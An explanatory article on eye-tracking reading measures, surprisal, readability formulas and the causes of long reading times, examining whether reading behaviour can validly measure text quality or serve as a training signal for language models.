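# What fixations, reading times and dwell measure when they are used to evaluate text

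## The measures, and what it takes for them to measure quality

Eye tracking means recording where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have used it for decades to study reading, because the eyes stop at one place in a text after another and stay longer at some than at others. An eye tracker, usually a camera pointed at the eye, records a list of positions and times. Software then assigns the positions to words and adds up the times to produce reading measures, such as the time a reader spent on a word before leaving it.

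Language technology researchers also use these measures. *A Survey on Using Gaze Behaviour for Natural Language Processing* (Mathias, Kanojia and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that use eye movements to detect sarcasm, estimate how hard a sentence is to translate, and predict how a reader will rate a text. More recently, researchers have recorded people reading language models' answers, hoping the recordings can help train better models. Website operators rarely have eye-tracking data, so they use a cruder signal, the time a page stays open. All these uses treat a reader's behaviour as evidence about the text. The strength of that evidence depends on what the measure records and what its user means by quality.

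### How the eyes move in reading

When people read, their eyes move along the line in jumps, called saccades, separated by stops, called fixations. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, puts the average fixation in silent reading at 225 to 250 milliseconds (ms) and the average saccade at seven to nine letters, for readers of English. A saccade of that size takes about 30 ms. The visual system suppresses its input during a saccade, so readers take in new text only during fixations. Individual fixations vary widely and can be as short as 50 ms or as long as 600 ms or more.

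Readers have to move their eyes because they see sharply only in the centre of the visual field, a region about two degrees wide. To find out how much of a line readers use during one fixation, experimenters replace the letters outside a small window that follows the eye, and widen the window until people read normally. Skilled readers of English use three or four characters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right, which usually includes at least part of the next word.

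Readers' eyes skip many words. By Rayner's figures, readers fixate about 85% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 35% of function words, such as "the" and "of". Word length has the largest effect on whether a word is fixated. Readers fixate words of two or three letters about a quarter of the time and words of eight letters or more almost always. They generally identify a skipped word during the fixation before the skip, so skipping a word does not mean they haven't read it.

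Regressions are saccades that move back to earlier text. According to Rayner, they make up 10–15% of skilled readers' eye movements, and most go to the previous word. Longer regressions occur when the text is difficult or comprehension is failing. The sweep from the end of one line to the start of the next also runs from right to left, but it doesn't count as a regression because it moves the reader forward through the text.

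### From fixations to reading measures

Four measures describe the time on a word.

- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word.
- First-pass reading time is all the fixation time on the word before the eye first leaves it. Much of the literature calls it gaze duration.
- Go-past time, or regression path duration, is all the time from first landing on the word until the eye moves beyond it, including time spent rereading earlier text.
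- Total reading time is all the fixation time on the word, rereading included.

Suppose someone reads the sentence "The bank waived fees". The eye skips "The" and rests on "bank" for 240 ms. It moves to "waived" for 260 ms, goes back to "bank" for 180 ms, returns to "waived" for 200 ms, then moves to "fees".

| Word | First fixation | First pass | Go-past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | none | none | none |
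| bank | 240 | 240 | 240 | 420 |
| waived | 260 | 260 | 640 | 460 |

The go-past time of 640 ms for "waived" is the sum of the fixations between reaching the word and getting past it (260 + 180 + 200). The go-past and total columns both add up to 880 ms, all the fixation time so far. Total reading time assigns the 180 ms of rereading to "bank", the word the reader was looking at, while go-past time assigns it to "waived", the word the reader turned back from. Someone looking for the word that caused the trouble will usually want go-past time.

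First fixation duration and first-pass time are equal here because the reader fixated each word only once before leaving it. If the 260 ms on "waived" had been split into two fixations of 150 and 110 ms, the first fixation duration would be 150 ms and the first-pass time still 260 ms. If the reader had skipped "waived", looked at "fees" and then gone back, "waived" would have a total reading time but no first-pass time.

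Readers often skip words. For *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles, creating the largest such collection for English. In ordinary reading, participants skipped 55% of words on the first pass and never fixated 36%. For fixated words, the averages were 194 ms for the first fixation, 218 ms for the first pass and 307 ms in total.

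How an analyst treats skipped words can change the average reading time per word more than the text does. The analyst can leave them out, as Berzak and colleagues did, or count them as zero. *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and Woolley, 1982) reports both averages for the same recordings, 239 ms per word with the zeros included and 327 ms for only the words that readers fixated. A "mean reading time per word" is therefore hard to use unless its author says how skipped words were treated. Total reading time is also hard to use unless the author says whether it refers to a word or to a whole text, because the total for a whole text grows as words are added.

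Researchers often sort the measures into early and late ones. According to the summary of this convention in *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* (Norkina, Chernova and colleagues, 2025), skipping, first fixation duration and first-pass time mainly reflect work up to the point where the reader has found the word's meaning. Regressions, go-past time, rereading and total time reflect the later work of building the sentence and fitting it to the rest of the text. The division is rough, because total reading time includes the first pass. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) counts total time as late only to the extent that it consists of rereading, which accounts for 200 of the 460 ms on "waived".

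Dwell time is how long a page, an answer or a region of the screen stays open or in view, whether or not anyone is reading it. (Some eye-tracking software uses "dwell time" to mean the summed fixations on a region, which is a total reading time.) In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph stayed on the screen until the reader pressed a button, which did not work for the first two seconds. The time until the press is a dwell time, and it includes any time the reader spent looking at the margin or still on the page after finishing.

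In an early study, Just and colleagues had students press a button to bring up each next word of a text. In one version, the earlier words stayed on the screen, and some students pressed three or four times in quick succession and then read the whole group. The interval between two presses therefore did not reliably measure how long a student had spent on the word that appeared between them.

### Does the eye stay as long as the mind works?

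The time a reader spends on a word is of interest when it reflects what the reader's mind was doing. The classic statement of that link is a pair of assumptions in a 1980 theory of reading by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. The immediacy assumption is that readers process a word as fully as they can as soon as they see it, finding its meaning, fitting it into the sentence and drawing what inferences they can. The eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on the word for as long as that processing lasts. In their words, quoted by Mathias and colleagues, "there is no appreciable lag between what is fixated and what is processed". If both assumptions hold, first-pass time directly measures processing time.

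As evidence for this, Just and Carpenter reported that properties of the words, such as number of syllables, frequency and position in the sentence, accounted for 72% of the variation in first-pass times from word to word. In 1982, Just and colleagues tested whether readers were still processing a word after moving on to the next. A word's length and frequency explained 23.8% of the variation in time on that word, but only 0.4% on the word after it.

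The 72% was weaker support than it looked. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, pointed out that Just and Carpenter had averaged the times of 14 readers and counted every skipped word as zero. That average depends heavily on how many readers fixated the word, and fixations are more likely to land on long words. Kliegl had run a simulation that placed fixations on a text semi-randomly, with no language processing. Word length still correlated with average time on a word, at 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and at 0.77 with eight. Part of the 72% could therefore reflect the greater chance of landing on a long word, rather than the time readers spent processing it.

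Later research also found the lag that Just and Carpenter had not. In 1986 Rayner and Susan Duffy reported that a rare word lengthens the time on the following word as well as on itself, an effect called spillover. It is usually about a quarter of the effect on the rare word, and it does not appear in every experiment or measure. In recent work with Chinese readers, *Parafoveal Processing of Orthography, Phonology, and Semantics during Chinese Reading* (2024) reports it in every measure except first fixation duration, while *Further investigation of the impact of foveal and parafoveal word frequency* (2026) reports none. Analysts now routinely allow for spillover. Berzak and colleagues, for example, include the properties of the previous word when they model the time on a word.

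The assumption also fails in the other direction, because readers start processing a word before they fixate it. Experimenters show this by putting a false word or a string of letters where the next word should be, then swapping in the real one while the eye is moving and the reader cannot see the change. According to Rayner, readers who could see the true word beforehand spend 30 to 50 ms less on it. (The difference includes any harm done by the false preview, so the true saving may be smaller.) That is a sizeable amount of processing to miss when the average first-pass time is 218 ms. The saving also depends on the previous word. In the 2026 Chinese experiment, it was 78 ms of first-pass time when the previous word was common and 50 ms when it was rare, so readers can look at a word for longer because the word before it was hard.

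Spillover and preview mostly shift reading time from one word to its neighbour. This matters a great deal when an evaluator is trying to find the faulty word in a sentence, but much less when they are evaluating a whole paragraph, because the time still falls within the paragraph. The eye-mind assumption is a reasonable approximation at the paragraph level.

But it is an assumption about processing time, which is not the same as quality. Nor does processing time track whether the processing succeeded. Among the readers Berzak and colleagues studied, average time per word had no relation to how many comprehension questions a person answered correctly. A reader may also look longer at a text because it is difficult, because it is interesting, or because their mind is wandering.

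### Judged quality, and how models learn from it

Quality must be defined independently of eye movements, or the argument is circular. The usual definition is judged quality, meaning how good people say a text is when asked. People can rate each text, for example four out of five, or choose the better of two. Ratings can show that both texts are poor, but one person's four may be another's three. Choices avoid that problem but show only which text people prefer, not by how much.

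In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements while 24 participants read a prompt and two answers to it, rated each answer, and picked the one they preferred. The study covers 652 answers, or 326 pairs. For 107 of those pairs, three readers all made the same choice. Many of the others cannot have had three verdicts, because each participant judged only 30 prompts, so 107 out of 326 is not an agreement rate. Still, only about a third of the material has a firm, shared judgement. A reading measure tested against the rest is compared with the opinion of one or two people, or with a split vote.

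Choices of this kind are the raw material for training language models on human preferences. In the older method, developers first train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score r. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people really made. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate scorer. For each pair of answers, it compares the model in training with a frozen earlier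 copy to find the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. The logarithm of that factor, times a constant, replaces the score in the same formula, and training raises it for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Reading behaviour can be an extra input to the reward model, or it can help decide which answer of a pair counts as preferred. In either case, if a text scores higher because readers looked at it longer for a reason other than its quality, training will produce more text that people look at longer for that same reason.

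### Three questions about validity

Psychologists met this problem when they began to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure reflects what it is said to measure and not something else. Developers of language model benchmarks have been slow to check for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Three questions cover most of what one needs to know about a reading measure that is supposed to show the quality of a text.

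1. Does the measure move with judged quality?
2. Does it stay still when only something else changes?
3. Does it add anything to the text itself?

A reading measure has what psychologists call convergent validity if it moves with judged quality. To check this, a researcher needs judgements and reading data on the same texts, and should say beforehand whether higher or lower values indicate better writing. People may linger over a good paragraph or read it quickly because it is clear, and if either result would count as success, the test cannot fail. These tendencies may also cancel out across a collection of texts, so an average relationship of zero does not show that the measure is unrelated to quality in every text.

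A measure of quality has discriminant validity if it stays the same when only things other than quality change, and reading times often fail this test. Rayner reports that a less legible font leads to longer fixations, shorter saccades and more regressions, even when the wording is the same. Reading times also depend on the reader's purpose. Berzak and colleagues gave half of their participants the comprehension question before each paragraph and the other half only afterwards. Those who knew the question spent 23.1 minutes on the articles, a fifth less than the 28.9 minutes the others spent on matched texts. Comparing two answers by reading time is therefore reliable only if font, layout, task and readers were the same for both. Bean and colleagues describe a similar fault in benchmarks. About a fifth of those they reviewed require answers in a fixed format, so a model can lose points on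 a reasoning test because it is bad at formatting. They recommend measuring the unwanted skill separately and correcting for it.

A reading measure is worth recording only if it has incremental validity, meaning that it adds information about quality beyond what the text itself provides. For example, longer answers take longer to read, so if people in a study prefer longer answers, total reading time per text will rise with judged quality. A word count would show the same relationship without any recording. The measure should therefore be compared with a text-only baseline, which is a prediction made from the text without any reader data. The baseline should include word length, word frequency and surprisal (how improbable each word is given the words before it), because all three affect reading times.

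Controlling for a baseline can remove most of a variable's apparent effect, as in an example that Kliegl and colleagues used for a different purpose. Six people read the opening of Camus's novel *The Plague*. On its own, the number of syllables in a word explained 32% of the variation in reading time, but it added only 5% once word frequency was in the equation. Words with many syllables tend to be rare, so word frequency could explain most of what syllable count seemed to explain.

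## Removing what the words themselves explain

People look longer at "diuretics" than at "drug", whether the text around the word is good or bad. Anyone who uses reading times to evaluate a text therefore has to estimate how long its words would take to read regardless of the text's quality. Three properties of a word, which reading researchers call the "big three", account for most of what analysts can predict about the time spent on it: its length, how common it is in the language, and how predictable it is from the words before it.

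### Length, frequency and predictability

Length and frequency are easy to obtain by counting a word's letters and looking it up in a frequency list. In the experiments by Just and colleagues, these two alone explained about a quarter of the variation from word to word.

Predictability takes more work to measure. In the traditional method, the cloze task, people see the start of a sentence and give the first word that comes to mind as the next one. After "the boy went outside to fly a", most would say "kite". The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. Wong and colleagues trace the first eye-movement evidence that predictability affects reading to two experiments by Ehrlich and Rayner. One put the same word into two contexts, and the other put two words into the same context. In both, readers skipped the predictable word more often and spent less time on it when they did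 look at it. Few words in ordinary text are as predictable as "kite", however, because most contexts narrow down the next word only weakly or moderately.

Analysts usually treat these effects as additive when subtracting them, which assumes that a rare word adds about the same reading time whether or not the context makes it likely. Sereno, Hand and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Parafoveal preview differentially modulates word frequency and contextual predictability effects during reading*. Their 80 participants read 240 two-line passages, each containing a target word of four or five letters that varied in how common and how expected it was. Both properties affected fixation times, and the researchers found no interaction between them. They attribute the interaction seen in an earlier experiment to words that readers could predict almost with certainty. Adding the effects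 is therefore a fair approximation for most text.

The OneStop recordings show roughly how large these effects are. Participants read some paragraphs in the original and others in a version that an editor had simplified for language learners. The words in the simplified version are slightly shorter (4.72 letters on average instead of 4.91), more common and more predictable. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Surprisal Takes It All*, report that simplification reduced these native speakers' reading time by 12 ms per fixated word, about 4% of their average total reading time. Shorter sentences may account for part of the reduction, but light editing of the vocabulary can evidently shift reading times by about 10 ms per word. An evaluator who finds a difference of that size between two texts should first check whether their words explain it.

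### Surprisal

A cloze test needs many people for every word, so researchers now mostly estimate predictability with a language model. The model gives each word a probability p, given the words before it, and the surprisal of the word is

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a word with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which gives surprisal in nats. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) gives one nat as 1.443 bits, so an increase in reading time of 3 ms per bit is the same as 4.3 ms per nat. Language models often split a long word into several pieces, and the word's surprisal is the sum of the pieces' surprisals.

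According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, reading time rises linearly with surprisal. A drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should therefore slow a reader as much as a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. If reading time were linear in probability instead, the second drop would add almost no time. Smith and Levy found in 2013 that reading time was logarithmic in probability, which means linear in surprisal, and Shain and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with more data. Brothers and Kuperberg reported in 2021 that reading time was linear in probability itself, but when Buggy and colleagues repeated their experiment with eye tracking in 2026, they found a logarithmic relation.

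The straight line also simplifies the arithmetic. If each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, the expected average time for a text depends only on its average surprisal, however the bits are distributed across the words.

### Where surprisal predicts well and where it fails

Surprisal reduces everything a language model has computed about a word to one number. The model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and it computes the word's probability only at the end. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) compared surprisal with the full lists from each of the 24 layers of mGPT, a multilingual model. The eye movements came from Provo, in which 84 native English speakers read 55 short passages, and from MECO's readers of English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. The paper tested whether each predictor improved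 on a baseline of standard word properties, using texts that were not used to fit the regression.

In Provo, surprisal predicted total reading time better than the best layer did, lowering the mean squared error by 291 ms² compared with 198. The best layer did better on the earlier measures, lowering the error by 57 ms² against 40 for first-pass time, and by 18 against 2 for first fixation duration. In both English collections, the gain from surprisal passed the strict significance threshold (p < 0.001) only for total reading time. The best layers were early ones, which suggests that first fixations depend more on a word's form and identity than on how well it fits the sentence. The comparison somewhat favours the layers, because each result is for the best of 24.

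The pattern holds only partly in other data. A layer beat surprisal on total reading time in the English and Hebrew parts of MECO, but surprisal beat every layer on first-pass time in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. An evaluator can't assume that a correction that works for English will work as well in another language.

Other research also finds that the last layer is not always the best source of surprisal. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that surprisal from shallower layers fits fast measures and ordinary reading better, while surprisal from deeper layers better fits the difficulty of complicated syntax. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) adds the depth at which a model's prediction of a word settles as a predictor, and tests it on six eye-tracking collections. As a check, it repeats the analysis with untrained models, which produce no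 consistent gain.

Larger language models predict text better, but Oh and Schuler showed in 2023 that surprisal from these models fits human reading times less well. For example, large models are trained on so much text that they assign high probability to many names that readers don't expect, so they underpredict the time people spend on those names. The same could happen with technical terms, and a specialist text would then seem to take longer to read than its words explain. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore use a very small model, Pythia-70M, for their main analysis.

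Subtracting the reading time that surprisal predicts leaves in whatever surprisal misses, and an evaluator can mistake that remainder for an effect of quality. A useful check is to repeat the subtraction with a second language model. If the ranking of the texts changes, it depended on the model and is weak evidence about the writing.

### Testing readability formulas against eye movements

Teachers and publishers have long used formulas to estimate how hard a text is. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, gives the US school grade that should be able to read it:

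grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Most such formulas were fitted to the results of comprehension tests. They use syllable counts as a rough substitute for word rarity. Ehara calculates that, with sentence length held constant, one grade corresponds to 0.26 bits of word rarity. That is close to the yearly growth in children's vocabulary, so the word part of the formula works as a vocabulary scale. The formula does not account for context, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the grade unchanged, although it would raise surprisal sharply.

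Gruteke Klein and colleagues asked how well these formulas predict the ease of reading. They expanded their study in *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025), which covers 611 adults, including the 360 native speakers from OneStop and 251 L2 readers with ten different first languages. The paper's latest version covers 638. The texts are the 162 OneStop paragraphs, from 30 *Guardian* articles, in both versions. About 100 people read each version of each paragraph, and nobody read both. The study counted reading as easier when people spent less total time per fixated word, skipped more words and made fewer regressions. Simplification saved the L2 readers 32 ms per fixated word and the native speakers 12 ms.

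Comparing different articles would have mixed up style with subject matter, since a text about monetary policy may be slow to read however well someone writes it. The researchers therefore worked with differences between the two versions of the same text:

change in ease = average for the original − average for the simplified version

change in score = score of the original − score of the simplified version

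They then correlated the two changes across the 162 paragraphs, and again across 790 matched sentences. A good measure of ease should change more where the editing helped readers more.

They tested 18 scoring methods: six traditional formulas, four newer statistical methods, two commercial systems and six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked the language models which school grade each text would suit. Most of the correlations with reading ease were low, many were not significant, and newer methods did no better than old ones. Almost none of the 18 predicted the change in regressions. Word length, word frequency and surprisal matched or beat them in most comparisons, and surprisal was the best predictor overall. The papers chart these correlations without printing the values. They do print the correlations among the predictors, which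 help to explain the result:

| Change in score, by sentence | Correlation with change in surprisal |
|---|---|
| Six traditional formulas | 0.0 to 0.4 in size |
| Six language models' grades | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Word frequency | 0.7 |

The language models' grades were therefore almost unrelated to how predictable the words were. Two traditional formulas, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, came closest to the big three, probably because they largely measure word length. Coleman-Liau has a correlation of 0.9 with word length.

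Without the control for content, most methods, especially the traditional formulas, appeared to track reading ease across all texts better than they did with it. Part of their apparent success came from differences in topic between the texts. The choice of language model also mattered less with the control. Across 32 models, surprisal from weaker models predicted total reading time better, but this trend was less than half as steep once content was controlled for. The main findings were similar for native and L2 readers, and for people reading to understand and people reading to find an answer.

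This is good evidence that surprisal tracks ease of reading, but it has two limits. Averaging over about 100 readers removes most of the noise, so the link would be much weaker for a single reader. Editors who simplify a text also delete some of it, so the two versions differ slightly in content.

Surprisal correlates only moderately with people's judgements of how easy a text is to read. Teachers compared 4,724 school reading passages in pairs, and average surprisal had a correlation of −0.43 with the resulting ease scores, so it explains less than 20% of their variation.

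### Subtracting the expected time

An evaluator can use the same three predictors to adjust a text's reading times for the words it contains.

1. Choose a reading measure and decide how to treat skipped words. It is best to analyse skipping separately. Tsipidi and colleagues cite recent modelling which suggests that skipping explains much of what researchers usually credit to surprisal.
2. Collect reading times for a set of reference texts, with the same kind of readers, task and layout as in the evaluation. These should not be the texts under evaluation, because a regression fitted to those can absorb the very differences the evaluator is looking for.
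3. Find the length, frequency and surprisal of every word. Include the same properties of the previous word, to allow for spillover.
4. Fit a regression to the reference texts:

   expected time = a + b × length + c × rarity + d × surprisal + the terms for the previous word

5. Use the equation to calculate an expected time for every word in the texts under evaluation. Subtract it from the measured time and average the differences over each text.

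Rarity here is the negative logarithm of the word's frequency, which puts it in bits, like surprisal. Times should stay in milliseconds, as in the work of Tsipidi and colleagues, so that the leftover time is in milliseconds too.

Researchers often add a separate constant for each text to the regression, because the words of one text are not independent observations. This can spoil the result if the regression includes the texts being evaluated. The constants absorb any overall difference between those texts, so the average residual for each text falls to about zero, and the information the evaluator wants is in the constants.

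Take two sentences about the same subject. The easy one is "There are many things to think about when you take this drug." The hard one is "Thiazide diuretics reduce renal clearance of lithium." Suppose that the reference texts gave this equation, with the terms for the previous word left out to keep it short:

expected time = 120 + 10 × letters + 4 × rarity + 8 × surprisal

Suppose also that readers fixated every word. The letter counts and grades below are real. **All the other figures, including the equation, are illustrative.**

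| | Easy sentence | Hard sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 12 | 7 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.9 | 15.8 |
| Average length (letters) | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Average rarity (bits) | 9 | 17 |
| Average surprisal (bits) | 4 | 9 |
| Expected time per word (ms) | 229 | 326 |
| Measured time per word (ms) | 249 | 316 |
| Leftover per word (ms) | +20 | −10 |

The expected time per word is 120 + 41 + 36 + 32 = 229 ms for the easy sentence and 120 + 66 + 68 + 72 = 326 ms for the hard one. Readers spent 67 ms more per word on the hard sentence, but the expected difference was 97 ms. After subtracting the expected times, we find that readers spent longer than expected on the easy sentence, not the hard one. The easy sentence also took longer in total, at 3.0 seconds compared with 2.2 for the hard one.

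### Ease is not quality

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a patient on lithium can start a thiazide. The hard sentence gives the fact that matters, that the body will clear lithium more slowly. The easy sentence is true of almost any drug and doesn't answer the question, yet a ranking by time per word would put it first. The leftover times, +20 and −10 ms, don't measure whether a sentence answers the question either.

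If the patient had asked, the better sentence would be "This drug can make lithium build up in your body", because it gives the same warning in words that most people know. Ease of reading is part of quality to the extent that difficulty gets in the reader's way, and that depends on who is reading and why.

The link between ease of reading and understanding is weak for skilled readers. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native-speaking adults found one version of a text much easier to read but scored almost the same on comprehension questions. People also don't always prefer predictable text. In one experiment, they rated the less predictable answers higher. This matters because developers can already steer a language model towards text that people read faster, and one easy way to do that is to include less that requires thought.

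### What the subtraction wrongly removes

The procedure treats the words as given, but choosing words is a large part of writing well. Suppose a writer puts "utilise" where "use" would do. "Utilise" is four letters longer and, say, 8 bits rarer, so the illustrative equation adds 72 ms to its expected time. If readers do take 72 ms longer, the leftover is the same for both words, so it does not reflect that "use" was the better choice.

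Correcting for surprisal causes a more serious problem, because mistakes are surprising. If "The bank waived fees" becomes "The bank waved fees", readers will probably slow down at the wrong word, but a language model will also assign that word a low probability. If its surprisal is 6 bits higher than that of the right word, the expected reading time rises by 48 ms, and the subtraction removes that much of the slowdown. The same can happen with a contradiction or a sentence in the wrong place. The subtraction also removes some benefits of good writing, since a well-ordered explanation speeds up reading by making its later terms easier to predict.

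How much to subtract therefore depends on the comparison. When two texts convey the same content to the same kind of reader, subtracting the effects of their wording would remove what the evaluator wants to judge. It is better to compare the measured times directly, as Gruteke Klein and colleagues did with their pairs of versions. When the texts are about different subjects, some subtraction is necessary because the subject partly determines the words. A text about kidney function, for example, may need the word "renal".

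It helps to report reading time in three stages: as measured, after subtracting the effects of word length and frequency, and after also subtracting the effect of surprisal. If a difference between two texts disappears only at the last stage, it was associated with how predictable their words were. Someone then has to read the texts to find out whether the less predictable one contains errors or conveys more information.

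## Finding out why a reader looked longer

In the lithium example, readers spent 20 ms per word longer than expected on the sentence "There are many things to think about when you take this drug". Subtracting the expected time gives the size of the excess but not its cause. Some readers may have reread the sentence looking for an answer it doesn't contain. Others may have been interested in the subject because they take the drug themselves, and others' minds may have wandered. Only the first of these causes clearly indicates a fault in the text.

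A reader may look longer for at least five reasons: difficulty that the reader overcomes, confusion that remains, interest, disagreement and inattention. These can occur together, and some can also shorten a look.

### Difficulty that the reader overcomes

Parker, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Situational enjoyment is associated with gaze behaviour during reading*, had 76 adults read 40 book descriptions from an online bookshop, which averaged 123 words and ranged in Flesch-Kincaid grade from 3 to 19. When one word was ten times rarer than another of the same length, the first fixation on it was about 3% longer, the first-pass time 6% longer and the total reading time 11% longer. These increasing effects suggest that readers stayed longer on rare words at first and also came back to them more. For descriptions of equal length, each extra grade added about 0.8% to the time for the whole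 text, so the hardest would take about 14% longer than the easiest.

Readers also spend time correcting misreadings. *Feedback beyond accuracy* (Van der Sluis and van den Broek, 2022) summarises earlier research which found that readers slow down on or just after a word with two meanings, and go back if they first settled on the wrong one. In "The bank was muddy", a reader who first thinks of money may jump from "muddy" back to "bank". This takes a fraction of a second, and the reader understands the sentence. Less predictable words also bring more regressions, according to Wong and colleagues, even when the reader has made no mistake.

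Readers often need this kind of extra time to understand what they are reading. An evaluator who counts all of it as a fault will penalise any text that readers learn from.

### Confusion that remains

If long looks reliably revealed confusion, they should at least pick out the words a reader doesn't know. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* with 20 students who had learned English as a second language. Each student read 30 articles from practice material for university admission tests while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Right after each article, they went back through it and clicked on the words they hadn't known, about 7% of the text.

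The simplest rule they tried counted a word as unknown if the student looked at it for long enough. Only 16% of the words it picked out were unknown to the student, and it found only 39% of the unknown words.

Some of these errors came from the equipment, which misplaced some students' gaze by a line or more in the articles' single-spaced, 10-point type. Individual recordings could still be informative. One student's gaze stayed on "ignominious", a word that student had not known, while another who knew the word did not linger.

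Ding and colleagues then built a program that used both gaze data and a language model's information about the text. They scored it with F1, which combines the two percentages above into one number, with 100 as a perfect result. The program scored 71.1, compared with 22.9 for the long-look rule. It still scored 68.5 without the gaze data, so most of its success came from the language model's information about which words were hard.

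An unknown word is only one source of confusion, and not always a serious one, since readers can often guess its meaning from the context. Losing track of an argument is worse, but it doesn't always make readers look longer, because someone who has given up on a paragraph may move through the rest of it quickly.

### Interest

It is natural to assume that people look longer at what interests them. Research on whole texts has produced results in both directions.

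Van der Sluis and van den Broek asked 30 non-native readers of English to read the openings of 18 *Guardian* articles and rate how comprehensible and interesting each was. They compared each reading time with the same reader's median. Readers spent less time on texts they found more interesting (a correlation of −0.16) or more comprehensible (−0.23).

The two ratings were themselves related. They shared 21.69% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, so interesting texts may have been faster only because they were also easier. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what remains of the link between time (T) and interest (I) when comprehensibility (C) is held constant:

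partial r = (r_TI − r_TC × r_IC) / √((1 − r_TC²) × (1 − r_IC²))

With the unrounded correlations, this gives (−0.160 + 0.226 × 0.466) / 0.862, or about −0.06. The same calculation for comprehensibility, holding interest constant, gives −0.17. Most of the apparent effect of interest in this experiment was therefore an effect of comprehensibility.

Parker and colleagues found that readers spent longer on texts they enjoyed more. Participants rated each book description from 1 ("hated it") to 9 ("loved it"). Time on a description rose by 1.3% for each point its rating was above the reader's own average, and readers spent about nine seconds longer on the most enjoyed descriptions than on the least enjoyed. First fixations and first-pass times were 0.3% shorter per point, and readers skipped slightly more words and made slightly more regressions. They seem to have read enjoyable texts faster the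 first time through and then reread more of them.

Total reading time per word did not change reliably with enjoyment, so people may have spent some of the nine seconds on something other than the words, such as a pause before pressing the key that ended the passage. The researchers had also not planned the eye-movement analyses in advance. People gave their ratings after reading, so careful reading may have made a description more enjoyable, rather than the other way round.

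The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. According to van der Sluis and van den Broek, readers spend longer on interesting sentences than on dull ones, but interest tends to shorten the reading time for the whole text. Their evidence for shorter times includes a 1988 experiment by Shirey and Reynolds. In *The effects of text-based interest on attention and recall*, McDaniel, Finstad and colleagues (2000) offer a reason why interest might save time. In their first experiment, people needed less attention to understand the more interesting stories. The researchers suggest that readers of an interesting story use less effort to keep their minds on each statement, so they have more left for connecting the statements.

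Interest can thus lengthen or shorten reading time, so a long total time is not evidence of interest. A quicker first pass combined with more rereading is a more promising sign, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from one exploratory analysis. *What Can Physiology Tell Us about State of Interest?* gives it some support. In that experiment, the first fixation on a text beside a picture tended to be shorter when people rated the topic as more interesting, except at the ends of the scale.

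### Disagreement

Readers who think a claim is wrong may stop to argue with it. In 1996 Kari Edwards and Edward Smith reported that people took longer to judge an argument, and thought of more objections to it, when it contradicted their beliefs than when it supported them. If readers first take in a disputed claim normally and then look for its weak point, the extra time should appear as rereading and not in the first pass. Judging time is not a reading measure, so it doesn't test this prediction about eye movements.

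Disagreement is a particular problem for an evaluator because it depends on who the readers are. Opponents of a sound argument would take longer to read it than supporters. If long looks lowered a text's score, a writer could raise the score by telling readers what they already believe.

An experiment can isolate disagreement by giving the same texts to people on both sides. Suppose supporters and opponents of a congestion charge each read one argument for it and one against it, with these illustrative times per word:

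| | Argument for (ms) | Argument against (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 300 | 330 |
| Opponents | 320 | 310 |

Supporters of the charge spent 30 ms longer on the argument against it than on the argument for it, and opponents spent 10 ms longer on the argument for it. The average of these two differences, 20 ms, is the effect of disagreement. The argument against the charge also seems to be harder to read, which adds 10 ms to the supporters' difference and takes 10 ms from the opponents', so it cancels out in the average. The calculation assumes that both groups find the same words equally hard, which may not hold if one side knows the subject better.

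### Inattention

People can move their eyes along the lines while thinking about something else. In *Do your eyes give you away?*, Steindorf and Rummel (2019) analysed data from 107 people who read two chapters of an Oliver Sacks book about music and the brain. Ten times, just after the reader's eyes had left a chosen sentence, a question on the screen asked what the reader was thinking about. Readers reported unrelated thoughts 18% of the time and thoughts prompted by the text another 32% of the time. The main comparison leaves out the thoughts prompted by the text.

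| Average for the chosen sentence | Thinking about the text | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time (ms) | 9,527 | 9,948 |
| Number of fixations | 33.3 | 34.9 |
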